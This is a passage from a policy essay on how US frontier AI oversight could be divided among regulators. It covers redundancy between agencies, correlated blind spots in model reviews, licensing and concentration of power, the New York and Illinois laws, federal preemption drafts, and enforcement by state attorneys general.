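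One body can also give developers a single set of definitions and deadlines. Erin Houchin, a Republican congresswoman who backed the June 2026 draft, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Few states have frontier AI laws so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

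Incident reports are more useful when one office reads them all. If Homeland Security collected reports of hacking and the health department collected reports of biological misuse, each might mistake a trick that defeated safeguards in both fields for an isolated problem.

Dividing responsibility can also leave the officials who see a danger without the power to act on it. In 2010 two Iowa companies recalled more than half a billion eggs during a salmonella outbreak that made about 1,900 people ill. The Food and Drug Administration was responsible for the eggs' safety, but the Department of Agriculture had staff at one of the companies every day to grade eggs for quality. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that these graders had noted insects and overflowing rubbish, but the FDA said nobody had told it.

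### The case for overlap

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the aircraft's rudder malfunctioned but the pilot landed safely by using other controls. Landau thought administrative reformers who cut every overlap between agencies were removing the same kind of backup. If the parts of a system fail independently, each extra part makes it much less likely that all of them will fail together. He saw the separation of powers and American federalism as redundancy of this kind.

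Overlap between regulators can also protect the public when one of them is captured or stops work. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the company behind Zelle, a payment network, and three large banks over fraud on the network. The bureau dropped the case in March 2025, under new leadership. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, could still sue the company under state law, and did so that August.

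Several regulators can try different rules, and others can copy the ones that work. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who noticed that the Act's June draft seemed to borrow from the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the same few developers have to obey every state's law, so researchers cannot compare companies under one law with companies under another. They can learn which rules are workable, such as whether a company can report an incident within 72 hours, but probably not which rules prevent accidents.

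### When two reviewers share a blind spot

Landau's argument depends on the failures being independent. Suppose two agencies review the same models and each misses 20% of serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the share that both miss is:

20% × 20% = 4%

Now suppose both agencies rely on the same submission from the developer, and it hides the fault in 10% of cases. Both agencies miss all of those. For each agency still to miss 20% overall, it must miss one in nine of the faults that the submission does reveal:

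10% + (90% × 1/9) = 20%

The share that both miss is then:

10% + (90% × 1/9 × 1/9) = 11.1%

Each agency is exactly as good as before, yet together they miss nearly three times as many faults. Adding a third agency hardly helps.

| Number of agencies | Faults all of them miss, with independent mistakes | Faults all of them miss, using the same submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
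| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding agencies cannot bring the last column below 10%. A single agency that could see what the developer had hidden, and spotted those faults as reliably as the rest, would miss 11.1% of faults, the same as two agencies that relied on the submission. Separate sources of information therefore matter more than the number of agencies. A regulator can get them from its own tests, employees who report problems, and victims of incidents, such as Hugging Face.

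A second agency can struggle to judge a company's risks if it lacks its own access, as American bank supervision shows. Washington Mutual, a savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, failed in September 2008. The Office of Thrift Supervision was its main regulator, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured its deposits and could in principle examine it too. Under an agreement between the agencies, the FDIC had to show that the bank was risky before getting access. In 2010 two inspectors general called this logic circular, because the FDIC needed access to find out how risky the bank was.

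A second agency also changes how often safe models are blocked and dangerous ones released. Suppose each agency wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, again independently. If either can block a release, 19% of safe models will be blocked. If both must object to block a release, 1% of safe models will be blocked, but 36% of dangerous ones will get through, because one agency's mistake is enough to release them. It is therefore easier to justify having two agencies review models than having two decide whether to block them. Legislators could have two bodies look for faults and one decide what to do about them.

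Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, warned in 2004 that people may check less carefully when they know somebody else is also checking. In the example, this would raise each agency's 20%. Two agencies would have less opportunity to rely on each other if each reported its findings before seeing the other's.

### Does licensing concentrate power?

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models, objected to having a powerful AI regulator at all. He wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 in reply to the paper that had just proposed regulating "frontier AI". A foundation model, he argued, is a general tool, more like a computer than a drug, so nobody can make it safe for every possible use. He argued that a regulator that had to guarantee its safety would in practice keep the full model from the public.

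Under licensing, the developer and the government would still have the full model, while everyone else would use a restricted version through the developer's service and could not study or change it. Howard argued that if these models turned out to be as powerful as supporters of licensing feared, this arrangement would give a few institutions an enormous advantage over everybody else, and people who wanted power would try to take control of those institutions. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and keep development open.

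Large companies' support for licensing made his suspicion more plausible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. Part of his prediction also fits events in 2026, when the US government for a time influenced which customers could use OpenAI's newest model.

One reply is that legislators can exempt small developers, as SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do with their size thresholds, so that universities and start-ups are free of most of these rules. But exemptions address complaints about paperwork better than they address Howard's concern about who would control the most capable models, because any newcomer that built one would eventually cross the thresholds.

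Another reply is that power is already concentrated without licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's blueprint, counts roughly five frontier labs. Their lead comes mainly from the cost of chips, electricity and skilled staff. A regulator that could inspect these labs might reduce their power over the public, because they alone now decide how much risk to take. Howard's argument is still a good reason to prefer inspection to licensing. A licence would add a legal barrier to the financial one, and a rule against publishing model weights would remove one of the few ways outsiders can get their own capable model.

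Regulating only how AI models are used also has a weakness, because a criminal who wants a model's help with a weapon will ignore the rules, and an accident can happen while the developer is still testing the model.

Later market-liberal critics share Howard's dislike of licensing but worry more about differing state rules. In a draft statute, Ball wrote that varying state rules on how developers design, train and release models discourage innovation and hurt competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, from October 2026, praised Senator Maria Cantwell's AI outline for relying on NIST, whose standards are usually voluntary, but criticised the outline for doing nothing about conflicting state laws. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports a milder argument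 that a single federal baseline would support innovation by reducing fragmentation.

These critics want one set of rules but not one powerful regulator, which is consistent as long as the federal rules stay light. Their point about start-ups is stronger for some state laws than for others. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office notes that California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, applies to developers of any size. But the heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on companies that can easily afford the extra legal costs.

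### New York and Illinois

In 2025, legislators in several states were working on similar bills. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill, and found that all three would require large developers to publish their safety protocols. It attributed this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill, after which several states moved towards transparency and away from liability.

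New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final act dropped the legislature's ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It takes effect in January 2027. Large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's main addition is the office in its Department of Financial Services that will assess the largest developers and publish a yearly report.

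Illinois's legislature followed in 2026, passing SB 315 shortly before Obernolte and Trahan released their June draft, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says that adopting the three states' laws federally would create national standards for transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection. The auditing standard seems to come from Illinois, since neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside auditor.

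If so, Illinois's law may add more than New York's, even though New York created the more visible institution. New York's office will depend heavily on what developers file, much as California's officials do. An auditor who can read internal records may find something no developer would have put in a filing. This advantage shrinks if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. New York's staff could also learn to ask better questions, because they will study the same companies every year.

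### What would federal law displace?

The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In March 2026 the administration published a four-page outline for a federal law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Federal AI Policy Framework* that it would remove SB 53 and the RAISE Act and put essentially nothing in their place.

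The bills in Congress would put something in their place, but they differ over how much the states could add.

| Plan | State laws it would displace | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Those that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports | No end date |
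| Trahan's reported revision | Only those less strict than the federal law | Not reported |
| SAFE AI outline | None that give stronger protection | Not in the announcement |

The June draft met immediate opposition. Brad Carson, president of ARI, said it turned the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text covers fewer subjects. For example, it would probably not preempt AB 2013, because that law is not about catastrophic risk. But unlike the June draft, it has no expiry date, so Congress would not have to return to the subject after three years.

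Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, states could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases. California could therefore refuse to buy a model from a developer that had skipped an audit, though it could not require all developers to undergo one.

The bill forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" without saying what "new" means, so California could argue that duties it had already imposed were not new. The ban also protects developers of AI models of any size, while the federal duties apply only above the bill's computing threshold. If a company learned to build a dangerous model with less computing power, federal law would not require it to report an incident, and no state could impose that requirement through a law aimed at developers.

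The pre-emption section has no start date of its own, so it would apparently apply as soon as the act became law, but developers would then have up to a year before they had to publish a federal safety framework. California might be unable to enforce its own requirement in the meantime. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Trahan's revision would do much the same, if the Politico report that Lau and colleagues relay is right. A federal minimum that states can exceed protects residents if the federal office is slow, underfunded or captured. It costs developers more, though they can often satisfy several laws by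 following the strictest one. The strictest law can be hard to identify, because one state might allow more time for incident reports but count more events as incidents.

The Clean Air Act offers a compromise, and Trahan's office cites it as a model for sharing power with the states. California can ask the federal government for permission to set stricter vehicle standards than the national ones, and other states can then adopt California's standards but not write their own, so car makers face at most two sets of rules. A similar arrangement for AI would answer most of the complaint about fifty different laws, but it would depend on the federal government continuing to allow it. In 2025 Congress and the president cancelled three of California's permissions, and the state went to court.

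Americans for Responsible Innovation now lists narrow, conditional pre-emption among its principles for federal law, so even some critics of the June draft might accept a limited version.

### State attorneys general

The FRONTIER Act would let states enforce its federal rules even where they could not write their own. The June draft had a similar plan, and Trahan's office says its several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure". Children's privacy law provides a precedent. In 2019 the FTC and New York's attorney general jointly obtained $170 million from Google and YouTube under a federal statute that both could enforce.

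State attorneys general who opted in could receive developers' confidential incident reports, their summaries of risks from internal models, and assessments by IVOs (licensed private assessors). IVOs could also refer developers' violations directly to them. An attorney general who thought a developer had redacted too much from the public version of an assessment could request a review, which the Under Secretary would have to conduct within 30 days. But states could opt in only under rules written by the Under Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for those rules, so an Under Secretary who disliked state involvement could delay it by not writing them.

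A state attorney general could sue a developer for failing to hire an IVO or for hiding records from one, and could seek both penalties and a court order to comply. The state would normally have to notify the federal Attorney General and provide a copy of the complaint before filing. The bill lists no penalty for a developer whose model merely fails the assessment, and states could not issue or enforce emergency orders. State lawsuits would therefore help IVOs get information but could rarely stop a dangerous model.

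The federal Attorney General could also sue a company to protect it, because a federal case would pause a state's case. The state could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A cheap settlement, or a dismissal that barred any new federal claim, might count as such a decision. The consumer bureau's Zelle case ended in that kind of dismissal, but James could still sue because she relied on New York's own law. Congress could protect states by letting them continue unless a judge found the federal outcome adequate.

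One advantage of state enforcers is that a president cannot dismiss them, a protection Congress can no longer give most federal regulators after *Trump v. Slaughter*. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, which makes these officials independent of Washington but not of politics, and some may sue an unpopular AI company mainly for publicity. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026, so more attorneys general will probably be willing to challenge the administration.

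Sending confidential reports to dozens of state offices would make leaks more likely. The bill exempts assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but it does not mention state public-records laws in that exemption. A developer might write less if it expected a journalist to obtain its report from the state with the most open rules. Congress could extend the exemption to copies held by states and let attorneys general read the most dangerous details in a secure federal office.

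Few states could afford their own specialists, but attorneys general often share staff and costs in large cases, as they did against tobacco companies in the 1990s. A joint technical team could serve all the states that opted in. It would be most useful if it had information beyond copies of what the Under Secretary had already received. States could use their own investigative powers to question developers and could take reports from employees who did not trust the federal office.
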